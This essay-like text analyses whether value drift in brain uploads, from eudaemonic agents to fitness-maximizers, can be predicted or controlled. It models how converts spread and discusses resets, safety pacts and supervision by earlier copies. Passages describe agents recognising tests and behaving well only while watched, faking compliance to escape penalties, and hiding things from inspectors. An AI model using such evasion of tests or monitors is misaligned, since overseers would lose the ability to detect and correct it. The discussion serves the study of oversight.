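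The preprint's theorem does not support its conclusion that nobody can certify a system's continued safety until the system stops changing. In the preprint's own example, a program counts as safe if it gives an answer for every input, and Φ restricts every program to a single input. No program is safe after that, so a forecaster who always predicts "unsafe" is always right. A designer could also choose a Φ that never makes a safe program unsafe, in which case the theorem would not apply.

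### When the shortest forecast is to run the agent

A question can have a computable answer that takes too long to compute. Astronomers can use a formula to work out where a planet will be in a thousand years without following it day by day. In *A New Kind of Science*, Wolfram describes systems that have no such shortcut. Predicting what they will do takes almost as many steps of computation as the systems themselves go through. He calls this computational irreducibility.

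Zwirn and Delahaye (2011), in *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility*, distinguish computational irreducibility from undecidability, since every step of an irreducible system may be computable. They treat Wolfram's claim that most systems are irreducible as a conjecture, but they prove that a universal machine, one that can run any program, cannot be sped up by more than a logarithmic factor. They add that irreducibility properly applies only to an infinite series of cases, because the fastest program for any single finite computation simply prints the answer, although someone must have found that answer first.

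Nobody has shown that a brain emulation is irreducible. If it is, the founders can best forecast a copy's life by running another copy through that life. On hardware a thousand times faster than the colony's, fifty years would take about eighteen days. But in a competitive economy, ordinary uploads would want the fast hardware for their own work, and a forecast that runs no faster than the life it predicts is useless as a warning. If uploads are conscious, each forecast would also involve a conscious being living that life. And if the copy became a fitness-maximizer during the forecast, the founders would have a real one on their test machine.

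Forecasters can often avoid this by asking for less detail. Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, studied rows of cells that are each 0 or 1. At every step, a fixed rule sets each cell according to its own value and those of its two neighbours. For 240 of the 256 possible rules, they found a way to group the cells into blocks and another rule that describes the blocks alone. Rule 146, for instance, produces patterns that look random. But if a block of three cells counts as 1 only when all three cells are 1, the blocks follow rule 128, under which stretches of 1s shrink.

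Whether an upload will convert is a coarse question of this sort, because answering it does not require knowing the state of every simulated neuron. Parents expect puberty without knowing anything about neurons. This is encouraging, but a system that is predictable in some coarse respect may not be predictable in the one that matters. Rule 110 can carry out any computation and is irreducible. Israeli and Goldenfeld could still predict, for example, that the five-cell pattern 01010 never appears after the start, but this fact is of little use. Parents can foresee puberty because they have countless earlier cases to go by, whereas the founders have no record of uploads growing old.

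Small differences also make it harder to forecast anything with a simplified model. If an error in the model doubles every day, making the starting data a thousand times more accurate extends the forecast by only ten days, because ten doublings multiply the error by about a thousand. *Prediction* (2010) gives the example of the roughly 10^25 molecules in an office, whose individual paths become unpredictable after a few collisions. The temperature of the room is still easy to forecast.

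A digital mind avoids part of this difficulty because its state consists of exact numbers. The founders can run it twice on the same inputs, with the same random numbers, and get exactly the same life. Sensitivity matters again if the inputs differ even slightly. Genetically identical animals can develop different characters, as can AI systems whose training runs differed only in the random seed, so the founders cannot assume that small differences will have no lasting effect.

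### Experiences that are not in the code

Exact reruns are most useful after a copy has converted. Investigators could then replay its life from a recording of its inputs, remove one friendship or one bankruptcy, and see whether it still converted. Beforehand, no recording of those inputs exists. The founders know the copy's starting state and update rule, but they can't compute from these alone what inputs it will receive over the next fifty years, because those depend on prices, future inventions and what other agents come to believe.

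To forecast one upload, the founders would therefore have to forecast the colony around it, including themselves. If they announce that a certain copy is likely to convert, its employers and friends will treat it differently, and the copy may change its plans. Melo and colleagues' informal proof uses an extreme case, a program that consults the verifier about itself and then does the opposite. An upload that heard a forecast about itself and cared about it could upset the forecast without trying to defy it.

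The founders could seek a guarantee that holds for any inputs. This may be realistic for a simple machine but probably not for an upload, because some sequence of deprivation, injury or persuasion might change almost anyone. They could more plausibly aim for a conditional forecast, for example that a copy will stay as it is unless it spends a year without company. This is useful if the colony can detect or prevent the condition. Restricting what the copies encounter would make prediction easier but would bring the colony closer to the fossilized world that Bostrom thought undesirable.

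### Agents smarter than their forecasters

An upload that enhances its intelligence may become hard to predict because it thinks of things its forecasters cannot. Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment theory, calls this *Vingean uncertainty*, after the novelist Vernor Vinge, and uses the chess computer Deep Blue as its example. Deep Blue's programmers could not foresee its moves, since anyone who could would play as well as it did. But they knew it would steer the game towards positions it ranked highly, so they could predict the consequences of its moves better than the moves themselves. As an agent becomes more capable, its forecasters grow more sure of the result even though they are less sure of how the agent will reach it.

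If the founders know that an enhanced upload of a cellist wants to keep its love of music and understands its own mind well, they can expect it to find a way to do so, even if they cannot imagine how. But this forecast assumes a known goal, and the founders are asking whether that goal will last. Deep Blue had no means of coming to prefer losing, whereas an enhancement might change what the upload wants. The forecast would then lose its basis, and greater intelligence would make the upload more likely to achieve its new goal.

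The upload faces the same problem when it decides whether to accept the enhancement. According to Arbital's *Vinge's Principle*, an agent that designs its own successor must approve the design without knowing exactly what the successor will perceive, think or do. It needs some general reason to believe that the successor will share its aims. Nobody knows how to supply such a reason for an upload, whose aims are spread through the same connections that the enhancement alters.

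This uncertainty depends on who is predicting. With enough paper and time, a person could calculate Deep Blue's next move by hand. The founders could likewise run the enhanced upload and watch what it does, with the drawbacks already described. But if the upload had become a fitness-maximizer and was clever enough to recognize the test, it might hide the change by playing the cello until the test was over.

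### What clean tests can establish

Watching copies is nevertheless the method that requires the least theory. The founders could run some copies through full working lives, count the conversions, and infer how the rest will behave. Suppose each copy has the same chance *p* of converting, independently of the others. The chance that *n* trials pass without a conversion is then (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the largest *p* that would still produce so clean a record one time in twenty, set

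(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

and take logarithms, which gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. Statisticians call this a 95% upper bound.

After 3,000 clean trials, the upper bound on *p* is one in a thousand. In a colony of a million copies, that is compatible with up to about 1,000 converts, though the true number may be zero. The same result would be reassuring for a colony of ten copies, where the expected number of converts would be at most one hundredth. To be similarly confident about a million copies, the founders would need to show that *p* is at most one in a hundred million, which would take 300 million clean trials.

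Even these figures are too favourable, because trials on identical copies are not independent. If the founders run the cellist 3,000 times on the same inputs, they get the same life each time and have done only one trial. Suppose instead that they devise thirty different lives and run each a hundred times with trivial variations. If conversion depends on the kind of life and not on the variations, they have thirty independent trials, and the upper bound rises from one in a thousand to nearly one in ten. Identical copies would also tend to fail together, because a new idea that converts one may convert every copy that hears it. A colony might therefore have no converts for decades and then many within a week.

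The bound also applies only to lives like those in the tests. Agarwal illustrates the problem with a machine that accepts every number between 0 and 1 above some threshold, and counts as good if it accepts at least 95% of them. A machine with a threshold of 0.04 is good and one with a threshold of 0.06 is not, but they differ only on numbers between 0.04 and 0.06. Testers who never try a number in that range cannot tell the two machines apart, however much computing power they have. Anyone who could read the threshold in the machine's code would not need tests, but nobody can yet read a person's future loyalties from a wiring diagram, so testers of uploads still face this problem.

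Short tests can miss changes that happen later. Suppose the founders run 3,000 sufficiently varied copies for one year each and see no conversions. If the risk is the same every year, the upper bound on that risk is one in a thousand per year, which over fifty years adds up to almost 5%, or nearly 50,000 converts in a million. If the risk is not constant, the tests may be even less informative, because a change that begins only after thirty years of drudgery would not appear in any number of one-year trials. Uploads need not age or die, so a test might never cover a whole life.

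### Limits of principle and limits of cost

With unlimited computing power, the founders could run every copy to the end of any finite life, which would overcome irreducibility and, for the most part, the problem of agents smarter than their forecasters. They would still lack a procedure that is right about every possible agent for all time, but they do not need one. They also would not know what will happen to the copies. For a particular upload with a finite life, these missing inputs are therefore the only limit in principle that matters. Even a perfect reading of its configuration would give the founders only a forecast of the form "if this happens to it, it will convert".

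Bostrom's doubt about prediction is therefore better founded for some of his four sources of change than for others. It is best founded for new ideas that spread from mind to mind, because nobody can test an agent against an idea that does not exist yet. Maturation in familiar conditions is the most predictable, since the founders can raise copies in those conditions and see how they turn out. Exchanges of mental modules are hard to predict mainly because there are so many combinations. A hundred modules form 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples, and running 3,000 trials of each pair alone would require almost 15 million lifetimes. Enhancement is easier to predict than new ideas but harder than maturation, because the founders can test an enhanced copy before releasing others like it, but each new enhancement makes earlier test results less reliable.

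## How rare conversions play out in a growing population

Tests can at best establish that conversion is rare. If one copy in a million converts in each period, a colony of a million copies gains about one convert per period. How much that matters depends on how fast converts multiply.

### A model with two types

Let *E* be the number of eudaemonic agents and *M* the number of fitness-maximizers. Eudaemonic agents multiply at a rate *g* per period and fitness-maximizers at *g* + *s*, so *s* is the fitness-maximizers' growth advantage. In each period a fraction *u* of the eudaemonic agents convert. A fraction *v* of the fitness-maximizers return to eudaemonic life, for example because someone resets them to an earlier state. The numbers change as follows:

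d*E*/d*t* = *gE* − *uE* + *vM*

d*M*/d*t* = (*g* + *s*)*M* + *uE* − *vM*

Let *x* = *M*/(*E* + *M*) be the fitness-maximizers' share. Adding the two lines gives the growth rate of the whole population, *g* + *sx*. To find how the share changes, divide the second line by the total population and subtract *x* times that growth rate:

d*x*/d*t* = (*g* + *s*)*x* + *u*(1 − *x*) − *vx* − *x*(*g* + *sx*)

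d*x*/d*t* = *s* *x*(1 − *x*) + *u*(1 − *x*) − *v* *x*

The term *s* *x*(1 − *x*) is the effect of selection. It is largest when each type makes up half the population and close to zero when almost everyone is of one type, because a difference in growth can change the shares only if both types are present. The term *u*(1 − *x*) is the flow of new converts from the remaining eudaemonic agents, and *v* *x* is the flow back.

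Because the common growth rate *g* has dropped out, the equation holds whether the population is growing or static, provided that whatever limits growth slows both types equally. *Quantitative Immunology for Physicists* (2019) derives an equation of the same form for two competing clones of cells in a population of constant size. Geneticists have long used such equations, and *Biological evolution through mutation, selection, and drift* credits J. B. S. Haldane with the original version, from 1928.

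### Why rarity buys little time

Suppose that no convert ever returns and that the colony starts with none. With *v* = 0 the right-hand side factors into (1 − *x*)(*sx* + *u*), and integrating from a share of zero gives

ln[(*sx* + *u*) / (*u*(1 − *x*))] = (*s* + *u*)*t*

Setting *x* = ½ gives the time at which converts and their descendants make up half the population:

*t* = ln(2 + *s*/*u*) / (*s* + *u*)

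If *s* = 0.05, for example, fitness-maximizers grow five percentage points faster per period. If one agent in a million converts per period, they reach half the population after about 216 periods. If one in a billion converts, they need about 355. Making conversion a thousand times rarer delays this by only about 138 periods, because the ratio of converts to everyone else doubles every 14 periods, and ten doublings multiply it by about a thousand. Halving the growth advantage causes a longer delay. With *s* = 0.025 and one conversion in a million, the time to reach half the population rises from 216 periods to about 405.

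Conversion produces the first fitness-maximizers, but almost all of their later spread comes from copying. If converts had no growth advantage, conversion at one in a million per period would take about 693,000 periods to reach half the population. The spread is also easy to miss for a long time. At *s* = 0.05, fitness-maximizers stay below 1% for the first 124 periods, then rise from 1% to half in about 92 periods and to 99% in another 92. The length of a period depends on how fast uploads copy themselves. If it is a week, fitness-maximizers reach half the population in about four years.

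These figures assume a very large population. *A probabilistic view on the deterministic mutation-selection equation* (Baake, Cordero and Hummel, 2017) starts from a finite population in which births and mutations happen at random, and recovers the equation only as the population's size goes to infinity. The difference matters when conversions are very rare. If one member in a billion converts each period, a colony of a million waits 1,000 periods on average for its first convert, whereas in the equation a thousandth of a convert starts multiplying in the first period. Rarity therefore protects a small colony much better than the equation implies. This protection fades as the colony grows, since a colony of a billion would have about one new convert per period at the same rate.

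### Bringing converts back, or making them unfit

Bostrom writes that if eudaemonic agents occasionally become fitness-maximizers, preserving the population's values requires an "at least equally great flux" in the opposite direction. Each flux depends on how many agents could change as well as the rate at which each one does. When 99% of a population is eudaemonic and the rest are fitness-maximizers, the fitness-maximizers must convert back at 99 times the per-agent rate of the original conversion for the two fluxes to match.

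Equal flows of agents into and out of fitness-maximizing keep the shares steady only if fitness-maximizers have no growth advantage. Suppose 10,000 of a million agents are fitness-maximizers, with a growth advantage *s* of 0.05 and a conversion rate *u* of one in a million. About one agent converts per period, but faster copying adds the equivalent of another 495. To keep the share at 1%, about 496 fitness-maximizers, almost one in twenty, must convert back every period. Bostrom's condition is correct as a minimum, but in this example the return flow must be about five hundred times the conversion flow.

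If the return rate *v* is lower than *s* and conversion is very rare, selection and return balance when *s*(1 − *x*) = *v*, so the eudaemonic share settles near *v*/*s*. With *s* = 0.05 and one convert in a hundred returning per period, eudaemonic agents make up about a fifth of the population. If *v* is greater than *s*, the converts cannot spread, and their share stays near *u*/(*v* − *s*).

Geneticists call such a result mutation–selection balance. Usually, a harmful mutation keeps arising while selection keeps removing its carriers, and the mutation's frequency settles near the mutation rate divided by the disadvantage. In Bostrom's scenario, the eudaemonic type plays the role of the harmful mutation, since selection removes it and only returning converts replenish it. Baake and colleagues also describe the "error threshold", the point at which mutation towards the less fit type is so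 frequent that the fitter type disappears despite its advantage. A society trying to preserve eudaemonic life would want this outcome, which requires a return rate of at least *s*.

Arenberg, Kuruc and colleagues find a similar condition for families in *Intergenerational Transmission Is Not Sufficient for Positive Long-Term Population Growth* (2022). If no one joins a high-fertility group from outside, the group shrinks whenever the average number of daughters per woman, multiplied by the fraction of daughters who keep the group's ways, is below one. Rowthorn observes in *Religion, fertility and genes* (2011) that religious people tend to have more children than secular people. Religious groups do not keep all of these children, so they are a real case of two-way flow.

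Spontaneous returns may be rarer than conversions. *Interactive Alignment* (Chassang, 2026) models agents that follow written principles, including one that requires them to share what they produce with humans. Chassang calls it "likely optimistic" to assume that such a principle is lost and regained at equal rates, since there are many ways to weaken or forget it and few ways to rediscover it exactly. An upload's love of music, which is spread through its connections, may be just as hard to regain by chance, so a high *v* would probably take deliberate effort.

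A society could instead change the sign of *s*, the remedy Bostrom prefers. If taxes and subsidies turn the advantage of 0.05 into a penalty of 0.05, the share of converts stays near *u*/0.05. At one conversion in a million, that is about twenty converts in a colony of a million. This is the usual case in genetics, and Haldane used it in 1935 to estimate how often the mutation for haemophilia arises. He reasoned that new cases must replace those lost because men with the disease had fewer children. A colony that knew its penalty and could count its converts could estimate *u* in the same way.

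*The Selfish Machine* compares people's selection of AI systems to domestication, in which breeders can plan ahead and select for docility. It doubts that even a ruthless market would favour selfish traits as long as people do the selecting, but it accepts that AI systems reproducing without human supervision could be a grave danger.

The penalty has to last. If it lapses after a thousand periods and the old advantage returns, the twenty converts and their successors reach half the population in about 203 periods, only 14 fewer than if the colony had started with no converts. The eudaemonic agents are then in nearly the same position as on the first day. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, reach a similar conclusion in a model of AI systems that depend on human support. Helpful behaviour established by control erodes after the control ends, unless people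 continue to reward it. They also find that when evaluation is imperfect, very strong penalties can favour systems that evade control or merely appear to comply. In the colony, a convert that passes as a music lover would avoid the penalty and keep its advantage.

### When the rates depend on the population

In the model, *s* and *u* are fixed, but both may change as converts become more common, for instance if agents copy their neighbours' way of life. In *Modeling the Social Dynamics of Moral Enhancement*, Sandberg and Fabiano (2017) simulate agents that play games with one another. These agents can alter how much they care about others' payoffs according to what satisfies them, so whether they change depends on whom they meet.

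Suppose that eudaemonic uploads convert at the rate *u* + *cx*, where *c* measures how readily they imitate converts. The extra flow is *c* *x*(1 − *x*), the same form as selection, so imitation adds *c* to *s*. With *c* = 0.05 and the original advantage, the time to half the population falls from 216 periods to about 115. With *c* = 0.06, imitation would outweigh the growth penalty of 0.05, and converts would still take over, but in about 921 periods. A tax on converts' growth might fail if their way of life were attractive enough.

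Eudaemonic agents could also refuse to deal with converts. In Chassang's model, barley farmers and hops farmers must trade with each other to make beer, which they need to expand. "Enforcers" send a share *h* of their beer to humans and trade only with other enforcers. Selfish farmers keep all their beer but can trade only among themselves. If *p* is the selfish share of the population, a selfish farmer's expected growth is proportional to *p* and an enforcer's to (1 − *h*)(1 − *p*). When enforcers give away half their beer, selfish farmers grow faster only if they already make up more than a third of the population, so a rare selfish farmer grows more slowly than the enforcers. In such systems, the outcome can depend on the starting share. *Lines of descent in the deterministic mutation-selection model with pairwise interaction* (2018) likewise finds that a population whose types affect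 each other's fitness can have several equilibria.

Chassang nevertheless concludes that enforcement fails in the long run. In a finite population with repeated mutations, chance will eventually push the selfish type past the threshold. Chance can also reverse this, but that is less likely because enforcers give away half their beer. With ten farms, one selfish newcomer has about a 2.6% chance of taking over, 512 times the chance that one enforcer takes over a selfish population. If mutations are rare, the ten farms would therefore be selfish more than 99% of the time.

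However, the long run may be too long to matter. By the same formula, a single selfish farmer among a hundred has about a four in a billion billion chance of taking over. Conversions that happen one at a time would therefore pose little threat to a large colony of enforcers. The danger would be far greater if many agents converted at once, for example because a new idea converted every copy that heard it. Two colonies with the same average *u* could then have very different prospects, depending on whether enough agents convert together to cross the threshold.

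Chassang's remedy is a "pragmatic" enforcer, which shares and excludes others only while its own type is a large enough majority. He finds that suitably designed agents of this kind can persist, and simulated markets of AI agents partly confirmed this. Like the upload that puts off its music until it has the resources for it, these agents must keep their commitment while they are not acting on it.

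The advantage might also change because converts redesign themselves. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) replaces random mutation with deliberate design and finds that, without further assumptions, fitness need not rise over time. Converts could increase their advantage or lose it, depending on how well they design their successors.

### Separate groups and alliances

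The equation also assumes that all agents compete in one well-mixed population. In separate groups, a type can spread within each group and still decline overall. *Multicellularity in animals* describes experiments on *Dictyostelium*, single-celled organisms that can join into a body in which some cells form a stalk that benefits the others. Cheats, which contribute less to the stalk, spread when experimenters make selection act within the groups, but in nature competition among the groups limits their spread.

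Dividing uploads into separate colonies would help in this way only if converts made their colony weaker, for example by stealing or neglecting shared defences. Bostrom instead expects powers full of single-minded workers to outcompete the rest. Either way, division would still slow the spread of a contagious idea.

Bostrom doubts that less efficient agents must lose every struggle. Plants cannot negotiate, but uploads could form alliances that include both types, and might use mind-scanning to prove that their commitments were permanent. If war broke out, coalitions might compete for the support of unaffiliated agents, and some eudaemonic agents might obtain guarantees from the winning side. In the model, this would protect part of the population from selection. Bostrom considers it a wasteful and risky way to get the security that a singleton could provide directly.

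### Losing share and dying out

Even when *x* approaches one, the eudaemonic agents need not die out. If no converts return, their number grows at the rate *g* − *u*, whatever happens to their share. With *g* = 0.02, *s* = 0.05 and a conversion rate *u* of one in a million, their number grows almost 3,000-fold in 400 periods, but they then make up only about one in 10,000 of the population. If the total population instead stays fixed at a million, their share falls in the same way, so about a hundred remain after 400 periods and the expected number is below one after 493.

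Bostrom distinguishes these two senses of being outcompeted, but the share equation is the same for both. The growth in the first case could not continue forever. Bostrom notes that even a civilization expanding in all directions at the speed of light gains resources only in proportion to the square of the time, while copying is exponential. Once resources run short, the eudaemonic agents' survival depends on whether they can keep what they own. If property rights are well enforced, a fixed number of these agents could live on their own holdings indefinitely while their share became negligible. Otherwise, the more productive fitness-maximizers could take those holdings.

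Bostrom counts a shrinking share for eudaemonic agents as a disaster because of the lost opportunity, and enforcing property rights would not remove that reason. Property rights protect only resources that already have owners. Most of the universe has no owner, and he expects the more efficient fitness-maximizers to reach it first. But his own goal is to maximize the total resources of eudaemonic agents, and their total can rise while their share falls. If they start with the whole economy and end with a tenth of one that has grown twentyfold, they have twice what they started with. The loss is the difference between what eudaemonic agents end up with and what they would have had without the converts. Its size depends on how much of the growth the converts caused and how much unclaimed territory they took.

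## Resetting, testing and supervising agents that learn

A society that cannot foresee which agents will change might still undo the changes, for example through Bostrom's safety pacts. Under such a pact, an agent's guardians may reverse a modification if they believe it has changed the agent in a way the agent would not have approved of beforehand. An upload can appoint a copy of itself, made before the modification, as a guardian that can reverse the modification within a set interval.

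Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, list a similar safeguard, in which earlier saved states of a digital mind observe the effects of a modification and then approve or veto it. The changed agent should not make this decision, they explain, because its new motives may make it want to keep them. A user who misjudged a modification may therefore no longer want to reverse it. Parfit's nobleman needed his wife as a guardian for the same reason, but an upload can use its own earlier self.

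The earlier self is an imperfect guardian, however, because experience may change the copy too if it keeps running while it waits. If the upload instead stores the copy and restarts it for the review, the copy keeps the old values, but somebody must brief it on what has happened since. The pact also works best for changes that have a date, such as installing a module. Maturing and absorbing new ideas have no date, so the upload would need regular reviews, and a change that became visible only after the interval had closed would stand.

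### Replacing copies before they change

Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, proposes keeping each copy's life too short for its values to change much. The operators save the state of one upload. They test copies of it with exhaustive psychological tests and staged situations, and observe its software directly, until they have a clear picture of its loyalties. Then they make as many working copies as they need, and replace each one after a short period of work with a fresh copy of the same saved state. Shulman thinks billions of such copies could staff an army, a civil service and a police force, and could enforce either a liberal constitution or a permanent tyranny.

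Resetting a copy removes what it has acquired at work, but it also restores any dangerous disposition already in the saved state, which testing may reveal. Resets also make tests more informative, because if every copy works for only one day, a one-day test covers the whole time it runs before being reset.

The number of conversions that resets prevent depends on how the risk of conversion changes with experience. If the risk is the same in every hour, a million copies working for an hour each will produce as many conversions, on average, as one copy working for a million hours. Resets then only limit what each convert has time to do. If the risk builds up over years of drudgery, resetting agents early prevents most conversions. In the model with two types of agent, resets supply the return rate *v*, which must exceed the converts' growth advantage *s*. If that advantage is 0.05 per week,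 the colony must reset each agent, including every copy a convert has made, more than once every twenty weeks on average.

If agents try to preserve their goals, the tested original has good reason to agree to resets, but a version whose goals have changed has good reason to escape them. Shulman therefore relies on copies that consent to deletion in advance. He uses the term "superorganism" for a group of uploads whose members will sacrifice themselves for shared aims, and thinks some people already hold views suited to this. Someone who cares about psychological continuity rather than strict identity might regard replacement by last night's copy as no worse than forgetting an evening. In a survey he cites, more than a third of the philosophers leaned towards the view that a person survives if a machine destroys their body and builds an exact duplicate elsewhere, while slightly fewer leaned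 towards the view that the person dies.

Short lives may also be profitable. People are much less productive when tired or bored than at their best, so an owner could save an upload at its peak, copy it for each task and delete the copy afterwards. Shulman estimates that this might multiply output severalfold for tasks that take less than about an hour, so competition would favour resets for those tasks. Resets are harder to use for longer tasks, because the agent must keep what it learns.

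### What error correction leaves out

In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023) ask whether an institution run by artificial intelligence could pursue a fixed goal for millions of years. They argue that it could, assuming AI systems that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a person, but they do not claim that such an institution is likely. They also acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to give advanced AI systems the intended goals.

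Error correction would keep the institution's programs and records intact. It can also protect calculations, for instance by running each step on several pieces of hardware and passing on the most common result. The number of duplicates needed at each step grows only with the logarithm of the calculation's length, so going from 10^15 operations to 10^18 takes about 20% more duplicates. But Finnveden and colleagues grant that this does not protect against "unpredictable changes that arise from correct processing of data". An agent must learn facts and adjust its rules of thumb to do its job. If its values consist of many intuitions and habits of thought, as human values seem to, learning may alter them even when the hardware makes no mistakes.

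They expect the values of designed agents to drift less than those of people. Human values change with hunger, age and social pressure, probably in part because such changes helped our ancestors. A designer who understood how training forms goals could leave out the mechanisms that cause these changes. This would reduce the risk from maturation, though an upload would keep whatever mechanisms the scanned person had. The risk from learning would remain for both designed agents and uploads.

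Finnveden and colleagues respond by giving less power to systems that have acted and learned for a long time, and more to systems close to a tested state. The institution resets agents whenever a task allows it. Less experienced systems supervise agents that must keep their experience, and testers repeatedly check those agents' loyalty. For important decisions, several agents with slightly different backgrounds judge independently and the majority decides. If each of five judges has an independent 1% chance of having drifted, a majority will have drifted in only about one case in 100,000. The vote doesn't give this protection if one persuasive idea has changed them all.

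The institution can also decide what its goal requires separately from checking whether its workers are loyal. Judges freshly loaded from storage decide how the founders' values apply to a new case, and the workers need only intend to do what the judges would want. Supervisors can check whether a worker correctly predicts the judges' rulings, and then whether it is motivated to follow them. A loyal worker that does not understand how the values apply in some situation will ask.

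### Telling drift from learning

A judge that learns something new may have good reason to rule differently, so a changed ruling does not prove that its values have changed. Finnveden and colleagues say that which changes count as drift depends on the goal, but they give three reasons to suspect drift. Suppose the colony's founders forbade anyone to delete an upload without its consent, and stored a judge to interpret the rule. A copy of this judge has heard cases for ten years.

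- *Its wishes contradict the clearly stated original values.* The experienced judge wants to delete bankrupt uploads against their will. Any sensible listener would recognize the contradiction, so a less experienced version can do the checking.
- *A short and accurate account of its wishes or reasoning would make the original version confident that it had broken a rule.* The judge still says that it requires consent, but in its last forty bankruptcy cases it has counted a signature on a hardware lease as consent to deletion. To catch this, the institution has less informed versions question the judge, and gives other systems the job of searching for accurate summaries that would make the original object.
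- *Its conclusions depend on things that it agrees should not matter.* The judge rules for whichever side speaks first. The institution can find this out by starting many copies of the original, presenting the evidence to each in a different order, and comparing their rulings. The copies can also advise on how to brief one another.

These checks can raise false alarms. Suppose the judge has learned that uploads can be stored for a century and resume their lives unharmed, and therefore allows creditors to pause a bankrupt upload. A fresh copy that doesn't know this may think the judge has allowed a killing. The judge can explain, but a copy that hears every fact and argument is no longer fresh, and a bad argument that corrupted the judge may corrupt the copy too. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that a supervisor could instead monitor selected parts of the judge's thinking for a change of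 goals, without learning the reasons for the change.

A conversion could also pass all three checks. Suppose every copy that studies the colony's finances concludes that music is a waste of resources, whatever order it hears the facts in, and the original finds a summary of this reasoning acceptable. By these standards, the agents have learned something, but Bostrom would still count the end of music as a loss. The checks compare an agent with what its original would accept, so they protect eudaemonic life only if the original would stay committed to it after hearing such arguments.

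### A research agent's year

Finnveden and colleagues describe how the scheme might work for research and engineering. Experimenters find the smallest change to a trusted system that gives it each necessary skill, and testers examine the result before it starts work. Suppose the colony wants such an agent to design a better memory chip, and the project takes a year of accumulated learning.

The most cautious rule would be to reset the agent every night and let the next day's copy read its predecessors' notes. If each day's notes take two minutes to read, the copy on day 241 will spend its eight-hour shift reading. Shorter notes would leave out the hunches and failed attempts that guide research. The notes could also pass on drift, because an agent that had become a fitness-maximizer could write them to convert its successors.

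The founders might therefore save a new snapshot each week, as Shulman suggests for jobs that require learning. But each snapshot is a new, untested agent. If the founders ran each one through 3,000 one-week trials, a year of research would require 156,000 weeks of testing, or about 3,000 years of running time. Even if the trials found no problems, some risk would remain each week, and no trial could include the next week's discovery.

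Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge that testers cannot produce some inputs, and that an agent that recognized such an input could behave badly only when it appeared. A long history, for example, would take a lot of resources to simulate. Other inputs are hard to produce but easy to recognize, such as the prime factors of an enormous number. An agent shown the factors could check them by multiplying, and infer that it was probably not in a test. The researchers propose supervising an agent closely whenever such an input appears, and using tools that read its thoughts. With an upload, testers could also hold thousands of conversations with separate copies, some under stress or simulated drugs, while monitoring their neurons for signs of lying.

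Supervision takes less work than testing every snapshot. A fresh copy of the agent reviews the agent's plans and blocks any that might be catastrophic, even if it cannot judge the merit of every step. This is easy in the first weeks, but in the ninth month the agent asks to build a chip whose circuits the supervisor does not understand. If the supervisor refuses, it may waste the year's work, and if it agrees, it is trusting the agent it is supposed to check. It could study until it understands the chip, but it would then have learned much of what might have changed the agent. The founders could use a chain of supervisors, each a month less experienced than the one it watches, but a gradual conversion might still go unnoticed because no supervisor would see a large change.

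The founders have more control over the agent's opportunities than over its values. If it cannot copy itself, own money or hire others, it has little chance to spread even if it has fully turned into a fitness-maximizer. When the year ends, they can inspect the chip, keep the design and put the agent in storage. The main danger is then that the agent has hidden something in the design, and this danger grows with how much of the design the inspectors cannot check.

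### Who could afford these precautions

An institution without rivals can most easily find and pay for so much supervision. Finnveden and colleagues assume an institution with uncontested economic and military dominance, which can ban AI systems it does not trust. Its own agents do not need to be competitive, so it can use very inefficient methods to keep them loyal. But Bostrom's problem arises among agents that compete, and a firm that tested every snapshot 3,000 times would lose to a firm that tested none.

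This reply therefore supports Bostrom's remedy more than it answers his doubt about prevention. Resets and supervision could keep a singleton's enforcers from turning into fitness-maximizers, but only once the singleton exists.

Shulman suggests that two states that distrust each other could staff a joint inspection team with copies from both sides' superorganisms. The team would run inside a program that both states could examine, send only short public messages, and be reset regularly to its saved state, so that neither side could use what the inspectors had learned for an attack. More states could join until the arrangement covered the world. But he warns that competition might change the uploads first. If an alteration raises productivity but also the risk of insanity or changed values, competitors may all have to adopt it. Over time, he writes, this could produce a population that earlier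 humans and uploads would have considered worthless.

The economist Robin Hanson doubts that superorganisms would be so competitive. In *Shulman On Superorgs* (2011), he observes that brains, teams and firms achieve much more unity of values than species, nations or the world, and he gives several reasons to expect this to continue. Copies assigned to different tasks adapt to them, and there may be no easy way to merge what they have learned into one mind. A single version that is best on average may be much worse at each task than a specialist. A large mind's values may not be separable from the rest of it, so parts that adapt to different circumstances may come to value different things, and it may take a lot of effort to find and remove the differences. Evolution has also long adapted people to work in loyal teams, so making them even more loyal might reduce their mental agility.

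Hanson thinks uploads could get most of the benefits of coordination from property rights, contracts and trade. For example, an upload could agree before its creation to end its life when it could no longer pay for it. These arrangements would not protect anyone's love of music, because they leave the competition in place. He accepts that workers trained for the same tasks will often be copies of one upload and will therefore coordinate somewhat better.

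His objections are strong against a superorganism that has to outcompete everyone else, and they match the problem with the research agent. They are weaker against a small group of guards doing routine work, because guards need less innovation and a society could accept some inefficiency in them. But if the society has rivals, it must still produce enough to support its guards.

### What resets would do to the agents

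Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge that frequent resets and some kinds of testing would raise severe ethical problems if applied to human minds. The same may be true of AI systems that are moral patients, meaning beings whose welfare matters for its own sake. They think it may be possible to design AI systems that such treatment would not harm. Uploads would have human minds, so the ethical problems would apply to them.

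Bostrom and Shulman hold that an AI capable of informed consent should not work without it, but that consent alone does not reliably protect it. Somebody may engineer the consent, or an unusually compliant individual may copy itself into a huge exploited underclass. Choosing uploads that do not mind deletion, as Shulman's scheme requires, carries this risk. Storing old copies would be better than deleting them if someone eventually restarted them. Bostrom and Shulman suggest preserving early AI systems so that people can compensate them once strict safety measures are no longer needed.

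Frequent resets would also make a eudaemonic life difficult. If operators reset a cellist every morning, it would still love music as much, but it could never learn a piece that takes a month to practise, keep a new friend or raise a child. If a whole population lived this way, its values would survive, but few of its members could act on them. Their lives would be close to the drab existence in Bostrom's All-Work-And-No-Fun scenario. A society could avoid this by resetting only its guards and judges. Everyone else would continue to learn, and some might convert, but the guards could limit what converts did.

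### Changing cultures and halted inquiry

A reset changes an agent but not the culture around it. A freshly reset judge must learn the colony's current customs to understand the people it judges, and those customs may have changed a lot since the founders stored it.

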